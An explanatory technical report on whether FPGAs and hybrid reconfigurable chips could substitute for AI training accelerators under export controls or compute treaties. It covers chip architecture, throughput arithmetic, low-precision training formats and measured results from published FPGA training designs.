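# FPGAs and other reconfigurable chips as substitutes for AI training accelerators

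## What reconfigurable chips are, and what training asks of a chip

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the owner can configure after manufacture. It contains a grid of small logic, arithmetic and memory blocks. A file loaded into the chip determines how the blocks connect and what circuit they form, and loading a different file changes the circuit. Xilinx, which AMD later bought, introduced the first commercially successful FPGA in 1985. *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture* (Boutros and Betz, 2023) describes mobile-phone base stations as a very large market for these chips. Makers of network equipment also use them, and chip designers test new designs on them before paying for fabrication. Microsoft's Catapult project paired every server processor with an FPGA.

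Developers of large AI models mostly train them on AI accelerators rather than FPGAs. Accelerators include graphics processing units (GPUs), which apply one operation to many numbers at once, and custom designs such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). They are expensive and specialised, and few factories can make them, so governments and treaty drafters have focused on controlling them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Several groups have also proposed compute agreements, which would limit AI training internationally by counting or monitoring computing hardware. Under either kind of rule, somebody has to decide which chips count. A state that cannot buy accelerators, or cannot use them openly, has a reason to consider other chips, including FPGAs, which are sold in large numbers for ordinary purposes.

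### The chips that go uncounted

Proposals for compute agreements mostly leave this gap open, and some acknowledge it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) expects verifiers to label certain chips as AI chips and exclude the rest, as US export controls do. It also warns that the label is hard to define, and that gaming GPUs pooled into one training run would be a major problem for verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) holds that any capacity sufficient to break an agreement must be under control, but it analyzes only AI accelerators and leaves consumer GPUs and ordinary processors to further research. One of the eight proposals it compares includes export controls on non-AI chips.

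*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question whether people could repurpose gaming GPUs and ordinary processors for dangerous AI development, but does not include FPGAs among its examples. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that US export controls assume restricted buyers can be stopped from pooling many weaker chips, but do not themselves provide a way to stop them.

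*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, defines AI chips as GPUs, TPUs and other accelerators, and adds that the term may include hardware designed for other uses that "can be effectively repurposed". It does not name FPGAs, so whether they fall under that clause depends on the technical question of how effectively they can be repurposed.

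The argument that a state could train AI models on FPGAs has five premises:

1. The chips can do the arithmetic of training at a useful speed.
2. They can hold a model while it trains, and move its data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.
3. Engineers can program them for training in a reasonable time.
4. The state can obtain enough of them.
5. The chips fall outside the rules written for AI accelerators.

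The argument needs all five premises, but most are matters of degree, and weakness in one can make another harder to meet. If an FPGA sustains a tenth of an accelerator's speed, the state needs ten times as many chips, and it has to buy them without attracting notice, then link, power and program them all. The premise about the rules also depends on how well FPGAs train. Under a clause like the one in the draft treaty, the case that FPGAs fall outside the rules weakens as they prove better at training.

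### Inside an FPGA

The basic element of an FPGA is the lookup table, a tiny memory that holds the outputs of a logic function. A table with K inputs stores 2^K bits, one for each combination of input signals, so a four-input table stores 16 bits and can reproduce any logic function of four signals. A one-bit register beside the table can hold the result until the next tick of the chip's clock. Ready-made wires run between these table-and-register blocks, with programmable switches where the wires meet. Millions of configuration bits fill the tables and set the switches.

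A designer describes the circuit in a hardware description language, or writes C-like code and lets high-level synthesis software translate it. Other software then breaks the design into pieces that fit the chip's blocks, assigns each piece a location and finds wires to join them (place and route). The result is the configuration file, or bitstream. Generating this file takes far longer than compiling a program, often hours or even days (Podobas, Sano and Matsuoka, 2020, *A Survey on Coarse-Grained Reconfigurable Architectures From a Performance Perspective*).

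Lookup tables can form any digital circuit, but they make poor multipliers. Multiplying two N-bit numbers takes on the order of N² logic gates, but only 2N input wires and 2N output wires. Because multipliers need so much logic and so few connections, they are well suited to being built permanently into the silicon. Xilinx and its rival Altera both did this in the early 2000s. The units are now called DSP blocks, after digital signal processing, their original market. A DSP block multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, an operation called a multiply-accumulate (MAC). In AMD's UltraScale+ family, each block contains a 27-by-18-bit multiplier and a 48-bit accumulator, according to *Real Time FPGA Based Transformers & VLMs for Vision Tasks* (2025), a survey of FPGA designs.

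Memory has the same history. Boutros and Betz compare several ways of building a 2,048-word memory on an older Altera chip. A single dedicated memory block takes up 0.22 square millimetres, while the same memory built from general logic and registers takes up 68.8 square millimetres, about 313 times as much. FPGAs therefore have many small memory blocks spread among the logic, so that data can be stored close to where the circuit uses it. *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2026) notes that some newer data-centre FPGAs add high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory in the same package as the processor.

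This flexibility takes up chip area. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one job, with permanently fixed wiring. Boutros and Betz cite measurements showing that circuits built only from an FPGA's programmable logic are on average 35 times larger and 4 times slower than the same circuits in an ASIC. Designs that make heavy use of the DSP and memory blocks are only about nine times larger than their ASIC equivalents. An FPGA's value for training thus depends far more on how many hard-wired multipliers it has than on how many lookup tables it has.

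In return, the buyer avoids the cost and delay of developing an ASIC. AMD's *Adaptive Computing Technology Overview*, a vendor's document, puts the one-time cost of a complex ASIC at several hundred million dollars on a 7-nanometre process, an advanced grade of chip manufacturing. Designing and fabricating an ASIC can take years, whereas an engineering team can get a new design working on a purchased FPGA within weeks.

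A GPU's circuits are as fixed as an ASIC's, but they execute software. Each instruction names an operation, and the chip fetches the operands from memory through caches and registers, computes, and writes the result back. On an FPGA, data can flow directly from one arithmetic unit to the next along wires the designer chose, without any instructions. Boutros, Arora and Betz (2024), in *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture for Deep Learning*, illustrate the possible energy saving with an older CPU that used about 99% of the energy of an integer addition on caches, registers and control. That figure would overstate the advantage of FPGAs over accelerators such as GPUs, because a single GPU instruction can operate on a thousand numbers or more, which reduces the overhead per number, and modern GPUs have dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices.

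### Classic, hybrid and coarse-grained chips

The FPGA described so far, made of lookup tables, DSP blocks, memory and programmable wiring, is the classic kind. Many FPGAs also have a few ordinary processor cores, which are convenient for running control software but add almost nothing to the chip's capacity for arithmetic. For AI training, chips with these cores therefore still count as classic FPGAs.

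Hybrids add a large array of fixed processors beside the programmable logic. The main example is AMD's AI Engine, a small processor that applies one instruction to a vector of numbers. Programmers write software for the AI Engines much as they would for a CPU, and configurable connections carry data between them. This array can hold most of a hybrid's arithmetic capacity, which makes the chip much more like an accelerator with an FPGA attached.

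Coarse-grained chips have almost no lookup tables. Their basic cell is a complete arithmetic unit with a little memory and a register that sets which operation it performs and where its inputs come from. The user decides how data flows through a mesh of these cells, so people often call the chips dataflow chips. The user can't build arbitrary logic bit by bit, but, as Podobas and colleagues explain, the larger units run at higher clock speeds and need far less configuration data, which makes compiling a design and reloading the chip much quicker. The idea dates from the early 1990s, when researchers were trying to get around the slowness of FPGAs.

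Because of these differences, a training speed measured on a coarse-grained chip or an array of AI Engines is very weak evidence of what a classic FPGA from a phone mast can do, even though all three are called "reconfigurable".

### One training step

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in matrices. Its training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats one step many thousands of times, and each step has three parts.

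In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the model layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs (the activations) by its own weights. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the chip compares these probabilities with the actual next token to compute a single measure of error, the loss.

The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Every layer needs two matrix multiplications in this pass. One combines the incoming error signal with the stored activations to give the gradients for the layer's weights. The other multiplies the error signal by the weights, and the result goes to the layer below.

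The optimizer update then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Common optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients for every weight. The update involves little arithmetic, but it reads and rewrites every stored value. When many chips share the work, they must add their gradients together before the update.

Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass. The weights don't change, so the chip doesn't have to store gradients or optimizer values. Training requires storing several times as much data per parameter.

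The amount of arithmetic follows almost directly from this description. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiply-accumulate per token, which counts as two operations. The backward pass has two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass, so it costs four. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total number of operations C is

C ≈ (2 + 4) × N × D = 6ND.

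Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. This approximation leaves out the part of attention whose computation grows with the length of the text. For models that activate only some of their parameters on each token, N should include only the active ones.

The draft treaty would monitor training runs above 10^22 operations and prohibit those above 10^24. It estimates that the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, respectively. Its unit of hardware is one Nvidia H100, an accelerator rated at 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 200 years to train the 70-billion-parameter example. Finishing in 100 days would take roughly 730,000 TFLOPS of sustained computation,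 or about 740 H100s if every arithmetic unit is always busy. If the cluster averages 40% of its rated speed, it would need about 1,840.

### Why the two jobs favour different chips

No chip keeps every arithmetic unit busy. Peak throughput, the rate with all units working, depends only on the number of MACs per clock cycle and the clock speed. Sustained throughput is the rate a real job reaches, and utilisation is sustained throughput divided by peak throughput. In an example from Boutros and colleagues, a circuit with eight multipliers in a row, fed with vectors of six numbers, leaves two multipliers idle each time. Units also wait while weights arrive from memory. The usual remedy is to process many inputs together, so that each weight, once loaded, is used for all of them. For an image classifier on an older Nvidia GPU, going from one image at a time to eight tripled the throughput, but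 the delay before an answer grew 2.2 times.

In inference that delay can matter a great deal, for example in a car that must brake. FPGAs do comparatively well there because they can process a single input quickly without waiting for a batch. Training uses large batches because nobody needs a quick answer from one training example, and large batches keep a GPU's many units busy. Boutros and colleagues conclude that inference with tight delay limits is the better match for FPGAs. They also list the advantage of keeping all of a model's weights in memory blocks next to the arithmetic circuits, but this requires a model small enough to fit on one FPGA or enough linked FPGAs to hold it.

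But an FPGA can perform every operation in the backward pass, because the designer can lay out whatever circuit it needs. Scher and Thiergart observe that some inference chips lack the operations the backward pass requires, and that a capable state could probably work around the gap. For FPGAs, the only doubt about the first premise is speed.

Speed depends heavily on the number format. Floating-point formats store a number as a sign, a set of significant digits and an exponent that sets its scale. The common ones are the 32-bit FP32 and the 16-bit FP16 and BF16. BF16 keeps the wide range of FP32 but has fewer significant digits than FP16. FP8 uses eight bits. Integer formats such as INT8 and INT4 have no exponent and often work for inference. Training is harder to do in narrow formats, because gradients vary enormously in size and each update is tiny compared with the weight it changes.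 In BF16 the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves the weight unchanged. Developers commonly avoid this by multiplying in a narrow format while keeping the weights in a wider one.

FPGAs can be configured to do arithmetic in any number format. Boutros and colleagues consider this a strength, but one that helps inference more than training, because training typically uses FP32 or FP16. That reason has weakened as training has moved to narrower formats. The draft treaty's cost estimates, for example, assume FP8. Narrower formats save a lot of silicon, because a multiplier's gate count grows with the square of its width. An FPGA's DSP blocks provide only part of this saving. An 18-bit multiplier has room for four 9-bit ones, but in the Altera design that Boutros and Betz describe, only two operate, because using all four would take twice as many connections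 to the chip's programmable wiring.

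## Peak arithmetic at low precision

The peak throughput of an FPGA depends on how many arithmetic blocks it has, how many multiply-accumulates (MACs) each block completes per clock cycle, and how fast the clock runs. A MAC counts as two operations, so:

peak rate = blocks × MACs per block per cycle × 2 × clock frequency

Intel's Stratix 10 NX is a good chip to try this on, because Intel, which owned Altera at the time, designed it for AI. Instead of ordinary DSP blocks it has 3,960 tensor blocks, which are DSP blocks rebuilt around many small multipliers. Each tensor block contains three units, and in every cycle each unit multiplies ten pairs of 8-bit integers and adds up the products. That makes 30 MACs per block. For the maximum clock frequency of 600 MHz, Adhiwiyogo, D’Souza and colleagues, in *Pushing AI Boundaries with Scalable Compute-Focused FPGAs*, an Intel white paper, calculate:

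3,960 × 30 × 2 × (600 × 10^6) = 142.56 × 10^12 operations per second

This is the advertised figure of about 143 TOPS on 8-bit integers (INT8). With 4-bit integers the rate doubles to 286 TOPS.

An ordinary Stratix 10 DSP block has two multipliers, and wiring is the main obstacle to adding more, since every multiplier needs new inputs. Taka's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning*, explains how the tensor block avoids this problem while keeping the ordinary block's external connections. Ten new 8-bit numbers enter per cycle, and all three units in the block use them. The other 30 numbers stay in registers inside the block for many cycles. This arrangement suits matrix multiplication, where each weight multiplies many activations, but few other tasks.

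The same formula gives a far lower figure for 32-bit arithmetic. *High Level Synthesis Implementation of a Three-dimensional Systolic Array Architecture* (2021) describes a design on an ordinary Stratix 10 with 4,096 DSP blocks, each completing one FP32 MAC per cycle at 407 MHz. Its peak is 4,096 × 1 × 2 × 407 MHz, or 3.3 TFLOPS. The Stratix 10 NX figure is 43 times higher. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 30 small multipliers in each NX block, and the rest comes from assuming a faster clock.

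The clock is the least reliable term in the formula. The 407 MHz figure is the speed one finished design reached, whereas 600 MHz is a limit that a design may not reach. AMD's Versal VC1902, for example, has 1,968 DSP blocks, each able to do three INT8 MACs per cycle. AMD (2022) rated them at 13.6 TOPS in total, which implies a clock of about 1.15 GHz. Taka assumes 600 MHz and gets 7 TOPS from the same blocks.

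The VC1902 combines FPGA logic with 400 AI Engines, which provide most of its arithmetic capacity, so its DSP blocks matter little for AI. Each engine does 128 INT8 MACs per cycle at 1.25 GHz. Counting each MAC as two operations, the peak is 400 × 128 × 2 × 1.25 GHz = 128 TOPS.

Even an ideal workload falls well short of these peaks. Taka and co-workers tuned designs that only multiplied 8-bit matrices already stored on the chip. The best reached 68 TOPS on the Stratix 10 NX and 77 TOPS on the VC1902, about half of each chip's peak. Some of the loss in the Stratix designs is built into the method, because the first tensor block in each chain only passes data to the others. As a result, between one block in 36 and one in nine does no arithmetic.

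### The largest chips beside an accelerator

The table compares large current FPGAs and hybrids with Nvidia's H100, the accelerator that the draft treaty uses as its unit of hardware. All rates are peaks for ordinary (dense) matrices. Manufacturers often advertise double these rates for matrices in which half the weights are zero.

| Chip | INT8 TOPS | Floating-point TFLOPS | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
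| Altera Stratix 10 NX | 143 | 143 (block floating point) | 16 GB HBM, 512 GB/s | 125 W |
| Altera Agilex 7 M-Series | 88.6 | 37 (FP16), 18.4 (FP32) | 32 GB HBM, 820 GB/s | – |
| AMD Alveo V80 (card) | 74.9 | 17.5 (FP32) | 32 GB HBM, 820 GB/s | 190 W |
| AMD Versal VC1902 (hybrid) | 133 | 8 (FP32) | external, 102 GB/s | 165 W |
| AMD Versal VC2802 (hybrid) | 202 | 17 (FP32) | external | – |
| AMD Versal 2VE3858 (hybrid) | 184 | 184 (FP8), 92 (BF16) | external, 20 GB on AMD's test board | – |
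| Achronix Speedster7t | 61.4 | – | external, 500 GB/s | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1,979 (FP8), 989 (BF16) | 80 GB HBM, 3,350 GB/s | 700 W |

A dash means no comparable rating is available. An FPGA's power use depends heavily on the circuit its owner loads, so a single number for a bare chip would mean little anyway.

The Agilex INT8 rate comes from Intel and equals the formula's result for 12,300 DSP blocks doing four MACs each at 900 MHz. The FP16 rate is on the product page for Altera's *Agilex 7 M-Series*. The Achronix numbers come from the same 2022 announcement by Intel, a competitor with a reason to make its own chip look good. AMD lists the Alveo V80 card at $9,495. Its chip has 10,848 DSP blocks, and the table uses the ratings of the Versal HBM family, whose largest members have the same number. AMD (2024) estimated the floating-point rates for the 2VE3858 before the chip existed,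 although it still advertises 184 INT8 TOPS for the finished product. CNX Software's *AMD VEK385 Versal AI Edge Gen 2 FPGA evaluation kit* (2026) describes the chip's test board, which is meant for developers of cars, robots and medical devices.

AMD also sells chips with more multipliers than any in the table. The *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2026) lists the VP2802 with 14,304 DSP blocks and 472 AI Engines. At the clock speeds AMD assumes for its other Versal chips, the formula gives about 99 INT8 TOPS from the DSP blocks and 157 from the AI Engines. The total, 256 TOPS, is still about an eighth of an H100's rate, and the chip has no high-bandwidth memory.

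The size of the gap depends on the number format. At 8 bits, an H100 is about 14 times as fast as the Stratix 10 NX and 26 times as fast as the V80. At 16 bits, it is 27 times as fast as the Agilex and 57 times as fast as the V80. The V80 falls further behind at 16 bits because each of its Versal DSP blocks does only one floating-point multiplication per cycle, so using FP16 instead of FP32 saves memory but doesn't make multiplication faster.

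At these peaks, the FPGAs perform less arithmetic per watt than the H100, despite their reputation for energy efficiency. The V80 offers 0.09 TFLOPS per watt in floating point, against 1.4 for the H100 at 16 bits. The Stratix 10 NX comes much closer, with 1.1 INT8 TOPS per watt against the H100's 2.8. The H100 dates from 2022, and newer accelerators are faster, so these ratios understate their lead.

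### What narrow numbers buy

Narrow numbers raise an FPGA's speed partly because manufacturers can fit several small multipliers into the space of one large one, as they did with the tensor block. A less drastic version is now common in ordinary FPGAs. For example, the Versal DSP block normally multiplies a 27-bit number by a 24-bit number, but users can set it to multiply three pairs of 8-bit numbers and add the products.

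The owner can also build multipliers from lookup tables, but this is practical only when the numbers are very narrow. The product of two 2-bit numbers depends on four input bits and has at most four output bits (3 × 3 = 9, or 1001 in binary). One lookup table in a Versal chip can produce two outputs from the same five or fewer inputs, so two tables hold the whole multiplication. For wider numbers, the usual method combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, then adds up the resulting bits. Two 8-bit numbers produce 64 of these intermediate bits, compared with 16 for two 4-bit numbers, and the circuit needs dozens of tables to add up the 64.

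High-end FPGAs have millions of lookup tables, so in theory the extra capacity can be large. The 2022 edition of AMD's data sheet lists a total INT8 capacity of up to 157 TOPS for its Versal HBM chips, of which the DSP blocks provide 74.9. Multipliers made of lookup tables presumably provide the rest. A training design could not use all of this capacity for arithmetic, because it also needs logic to move data, control the memory and run the optimizer.

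For a time, FPGAs had an advantage over GPUs in very narrow formats. *Exploration of Low Numeric Precision Deep Learning Inference Using Intel FPGAs* (2018) compared a modelled Stratix 10 design with a gaming GPU, Nvidia's Titan X, on networks reduced to 1-bit numbers. On one image classifier, the FPGA design processed 10,073 images per second and the GPU 3,977, even when the GPU processed 128 images together. The GPU had no circuits for anything narrower than 8 bits, so it padded each 1-bit number to 8. The comparison covered inference, and nobody trains large language models with 1-bit gradients. Accelerators have also gained 4-bit hardware since then, so FPGAs keep their advantage only in widths and formats that GPU makers have not built in.

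### What reconfigurability costs

In the measurements that Boutros and Betz cite, a circuit built only from an FPGA's programmable logic is 35 times larger and 4 times slower than its fixed-chip equivalent, so it does about 1/140 of the work per square millimetre of silicon. Designs that make heavy use of DSP and memory blocks are about nine times larger, so they do about 1/36 of the work per square millimetre if they are also 4 times slower.

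Most of the lost speed comes from the wiring. A clock cycle must be long enough for the slowest signal on the chip to get from one register to the next, and on an FPGA that signal passes through a series of programmable switches that each delay it. Large designs make this worse. In the Stratix designs, using more tensor blocks in parallel means sending the same numbers to more places at once, which crowds the wiring and can lower the clock speed of the whole chip. On the VC1902, Taka counts the AI Engines at 1.25 GHz and the DSP blocks in the programmable part of the same chip at 600 MHz.

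Hard-wiring more of the arithmetic recovers much of the loss. Taka designed a fixed block for matrix multiplication and simulated an FPGA containing it. For matrices with many zeros, designs using the block ran at up to 5 times the clock speed of designs built from conventional FPGA parts and used up to 10.9 times less area.

But this remedy changes which chips are useful to a state looking for uncounted hardware. The chips with the best 8-bit rates in the table have tensor blocks or AI Engines, which manufacturers added largely for AI. An FPGA in an older phone mast or network switch has only ordinary DSP blocks, so its peak rate is lower.

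### Which formats are good enough for training

A chip's 8-bit arithmetic rate matters for training only if a network can learn with 8-bit numbers. The main difficulty is that small updates vanish when the chip rounds each result to the nearest number the format can represent. For example, a BF16 weight of 1 stays at 1 however many times the chip adds 0.001 to it.

Stochastic rounding solves this by rounding up or down at random, with odds that depend on the distance. Suppose neighbouring numbers in a format are ε apart, and x lies between two of them, with ⌊x⌋ the lower one. Then

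x rounds up to ⌊x⌋ + ε with probability (x − ⌊x⌋)/ε, and otherwise down to ⌊x⌋.

The average result is exactly x. In the BF16 example, the weight now has a 13% chance of rising by 0.0078 at each update, so after a thousand updates it has risen by about 1 on average, which is the correct amount.

In *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision*, Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues (2015) trained small image classifiers using 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an assumed binary point and no exponent. They kept weights, activations, gradients and updates all in 16 bits. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, training with ordinary rounding failed to converge. With stochastic rounding and 14 of the 16 bits after the point, the error rate was 0.83%, against 0.77% for FP32. On a harder task, sorting small colour photographs into ten classes, the error rate was 25.4%, against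 24.6% for FP32. With 12 bits after the point, the photograph classifier stopped improving at 28.8%, but switching to 20-bit numbers for another 15 to 20 passes through the data brought it close to the FP32 result.

Gupta and colleagues also built a matrix multiplier on a Xilinx Kintex FPGA, using 784 DSP blocks in a 28-by-28 grid. At an estimated 166 MHz, the formula gives 784 × 2 × 166 MHz = 260 billion operations per second. At an estimated 7 watts, the multiplier was 7 to 37 times as energy-efficient as the laptop processor and GPUs in their comparison. Stochastic rounding took only 28 extra DSP blocks. The circuit added a random number to the digits it was about to discard, so that they carried over into the remaining digits with the right probability. However, the FPGA only multiplied matrices, and the learning results came from software that simulated 16-bit arithmetic. The experiment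 showed that the method was sound and the circuit feasible, but the networks were tiny by current standards.

Fixed-point numbers cover only a narrow range, while giving every number its own exponent takes extra bits and circuitry. Block floating point is a compromise in which a group of numbers shares one exponent and each number keeps only a small integer of its own. To multiply matrices in this format, the chip multiplies and adds the integers as usual and handles the exponents once for the whole group. The tensor blocks in the Stratix 10 NX can therefore process block floating point at full integer speed. They reach 143 TFLOPS with Intel's "Block FP16", which uses 8-bit integers, and 286 TFLOPS with "Block FP12", which uses 4-bit integers.

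These names can be misleading because Block FP16 is much less precise than ordinary FP16. The largest number in a group sets the scale for the whole group. Suppose a group contains 1, 0.5 and 0.005, and each is stored as an 8-bit integer that counts steps of 1/64. The first two become 64 and 32, but 0.005 is about a third of a step and rounds to zero. With 4-bit integers and steps of 1/4, anything below 1/8 rounds to zero. Intel marketed the chip for inference, and EEJournal noted at the time that the higher-precision blocks in Intel's earlier FPGAs would be more useful for training.

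Ordinary floating-point formats can also save chip area. Tatsumi, Filip and colleagues (2022), in *Mixing Low-Precision Formats in Multiply-Accumulate Units for DNN Training*, compared circuits for training and found that narrow floating-point multipliers use chip area more effectively than fixed-point ones, because only the significant digits need multiplying, while the exponents are added. A common version of FP8 has four significant binary digits, including one that is always 1 for normal numbers and so isn't stored, whereas INT8 multiplies all eight bits. Fixed-point circuits were smaller for the running total, although converting between the two formats could use up the saving.

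Tatsumi and colleagues also found that training does not need much of the floating-point standard. Supporting its rules for extremely small numbers, invalid results and intermediate rounding took up considerable chip area and did almost nothing for accuracy. Unlike a GPU's owner, an FPGA designer can leave this support out. This saves area only in multipliers built from programmable logic, not in those already fixed in the DSP blocks. One precaution, loss scaling, was essential at low precision. The chip multiplies the loss by a large factor before the backward pass so that small gradients stay within range, then divides the gradients by the same factor before updating the weights.

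Since those experiments, 8-bit training has worked at full scale. DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the matrix multiplications in training V3, the basis of DeepSeek-R1. V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active on each token. DeepSeek kept sensitive parts of the computation, such as attention and normalization, in wider formats. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model in 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens and got test scores close to those of an FP8 run. Their format, NVFP4, gives each group of 16 numbers a shared scale, much like block floating point. They used stochastic rounding for the gradients and left some layers in higher precision. So low precision is no longer a serious objection to training on FPGAs, provided the chip can also do some wider arithmetic.

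Most FPGAs lack hardware support for the formats that succeeded. Among the FPGAs and hybrids in the table, only the 2VE3858 has a listed FP8 rate, which comes from its AI Engines. These also support BF16 and two shared-exponent formats, MX6 and MX9. The AI Engines in the older VC1902 support FP32 but not BF16. Altera has also put tensor blocks in some newer chips, and Intel's *Agilex 7 FPGAs and SoCs Device Overview* lists up to 57 INT8 TOPS for the D-Series, along with FP32 and a 19-bit floating-point format.

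On other FPGAs, a designer can convert NVFP4's 4-bit numbers to integers. The numbers have only eight possible magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Doubling them gives whole numbers up to 12, which an INT8 multiplier can handle exactly. They do not fit in INT4, which stops at 7, so on a Stratix 10 NX the 4-bit format would run at the 8-bit rate of 143 TOPS at best. NVFP4 also puts its numbers in groups of 16, while each tensor unit sums ten products. Splitting a group evenly between two units leaves two multipliers idle in each, which lowers the peak to about 114 TOPS. An H100 has no 4-bit floating-point circuits either, but its successors do, and they run such formats faster than FP8.

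## Training speeds reached in practice

No working design reaches its FPGA's rated peak, and three things account for most of the shortfall. Some arithmetic blocks do no matrix multiplication, because the designer left them unused or needed them for other jobs. The clock runs slower than the rating assumes. And for part of the time the remaining blocks have nothing useful to multiply, because data has not arrived or because a layer's shape fits the circuit badly. Sustained throughput is the product:

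sustained rate = rated peak × share of blocks multiplying × (actual clock / rated clock) × share of useful work

In *Beyond Peak Performance*, Boutros, Nurvitadhi and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Intel, the chip's maker, published enough detail to fill in every term for the Stratix 10 NX. They configured the chip as a neural network processor, copying the published design of Microsoft's Brainwave, and ran inference on it. Of the 3,960 tensor blocks, 2,240 (57%) multiplied matrices, 800 handled simpler multiplications, 560 only passed data to their neighbours, and 360 were unused. The clock ran at 300 MHz, half the rated 600. This configuration alone lowered the chip's peak from 143 TOPS to 143 × 0.57 × 0.5, or about 40.

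How busy the multiplying blocks were depended on the network. A wide recurrent network, which works through a sequence one step at a time, kept them 80% busy. It gave the best result, 32.4 TOPS, or 23% of the advertised 143 TOPS. A five-layer network with narrow layers kept them 11% busy and reached 4.3 TOPS, or 3% of the advertised speed.

A utilisation figure means little unless the reader knows which peak it is measured against. Researchers usually divide achieved throughput by the peak of the circuit they built, which doesn't account for the chip's unused blocks or the circuit's slow clock. A buyer estimating how many chips are needed should instead have throughput divided by the chip's full peak, with every block running at the maximum clock speed.

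### The training designs

Most published work on FPGA training concerns convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding small grids of weights, called kernels, across them. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, which Gupta and colleagues also used in their 16-bit experiments. The table lists three designs and their rates in billions of operations per second.

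| Design | Chip or board | Format | Peak as built | Sustained | Share of that peak | GPU's speed on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler-generated trainer (2019) | Stratix 10 GX | 16-bit fixed point | 1,966 | 479 | 24% | 4.9 times faster (Titan XP) |
| DarkFPGA (2020) | Xilinx VU9P | INT8 | 1,638 | 1,417 | 86% | 6.2 times faster (GTX 1080 Ti) |
| LocalTrain (2026) | AMD KV260 | INT8 | 205 | 62 | 30% | 1.9 times faster (Jetson Orin Nano) |

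The Titan XP and GTX 1080 Ti are consumer graphics cards from 2017, and the Jetson is a small module for robots and cameras. None of the three is a data-centre accelerator.

*Automatic Compiler Based FPGA Accelerator for CNN Training* (Venkataramanaiah, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes the oldest design. The paper's compiler reads a description of a network and assembles a training circuit for it from handwritten modules. The largest circuit had 4,096 multiply-accumulate units running at 240 MHz and used all 5,760 of the chip's DSP blocks, each of which contains two multipliers. In a simulation of the finished circuit, it performed 479 billion operations per second, about 9% of what the chip's multipliers could do at that clock speed.

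Part of the loss comes from the backward pass. The circuit computes an 8-by-8 patch of output positions at once, which suits the forward pass, where the output is an image. But the gradient of a 3-by-3 kernel has only nine positions, so computing one kernel at a time would leave 55 of every 64 units idle. Venkataramanaiah and colleagues added logic that processes four kernels at once, which cut the computing time of this stage to a quarter. The stage that computes gradients and updates weights still took 51% of the total time, largely because it reads old weights and gradients from external memory and writes new ones back.

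Larger versions of the design reached a smaller share of their own peak speed: 33% with 1,024 arithmetic units, 29% with 2,048, and 24% with 4,096. Quadrupling the number of units therefore made the design 2.9 times as fast.

The comparison with the Titan XP depends on batch size. The FPGA processed the images in a batch one after another, so its speed was the same for any batch size. The GPU performed 331 billion operations per second on single images and 2,354 billion on batches of 40. The FPGA was therefore 1.4 times as fast as the GPU on single images and about a fifth as fast on batches of 40. Venkataramanaiah and colleagues note that small batches can also train a network reliably. Small batches may be enough for a small classifier on a battery-powered device, but developers of large language models train on batches of millions of tokens.

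*Towards efficient deep neural network training by FPGA-based batch-level parallelism* (Luo, Sit and colleagues, 2020) describes DarkFPGA, a design that stores the same pixel from 128 images in a batch side by side in memory, so that one read supplies 128 parallel lanes. Each lane has 32 multipliers, which gives 4,096 multiply-accumulates per cycle. At 200 MHz the peak is 1,638 billion operations per second, and the design sustained 86% of that peak over a whole training step.

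That is a very good result, and it shows that the backward pass doesn't have to leave an FPGA idle most of the time. But the circuit is small for its chip. AMD rates the Alveo U200, a card with essentially the same chip, at 18.6 INT8 TOPS, and DarkFPGA reaches about 8% of that.

A larger or faster circuit would have been hard to build because wiring delays slow any large FPGA design. The VU9P also consists of several regions with slow connections between them. Luo and colleagues added registers along the busiest paths and split the multiplier array into two halves, each confined to one region. They warn that a design like theirs may still miss its target clock speed or fail place and route.

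They also tested using an FPGA for only the matrix multiplication and an ordinary processor for the rest. A training step took 65 seconds on the processor alone and 3.7 seconds with the FPGA added. The processor spent 84% of those 3.7 seconds rearranging image data into matrices. Moving everything onto the FPGA cut the step to 0.33 seconds. Benchmarks that time only matrix multiplication, such as Taka's, leave out this kind of overhead.

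The GTX 1080 Ti finished the same step in 0.053 seconds with standard TensorFlow, 6.2 times as fast as the FPGA. With Darknet, the lighter framework that DarkFPGA grew out of, it took 0.126 seconds, 2.6 times as fast as the FPGA. The GPU was faster even though it used 32-bit numbers and the FPGA used 8-bit ones. Based on the amount of work in a step, the GPU must have sustained about 8.8 TFLOPS with TensorFlow, nearly four times what the similar Titan XP managed in the 2019 study. That study used smaller networks, which don't give a GPU enough work to keep it busy and so make the FPGA look better by comparison.

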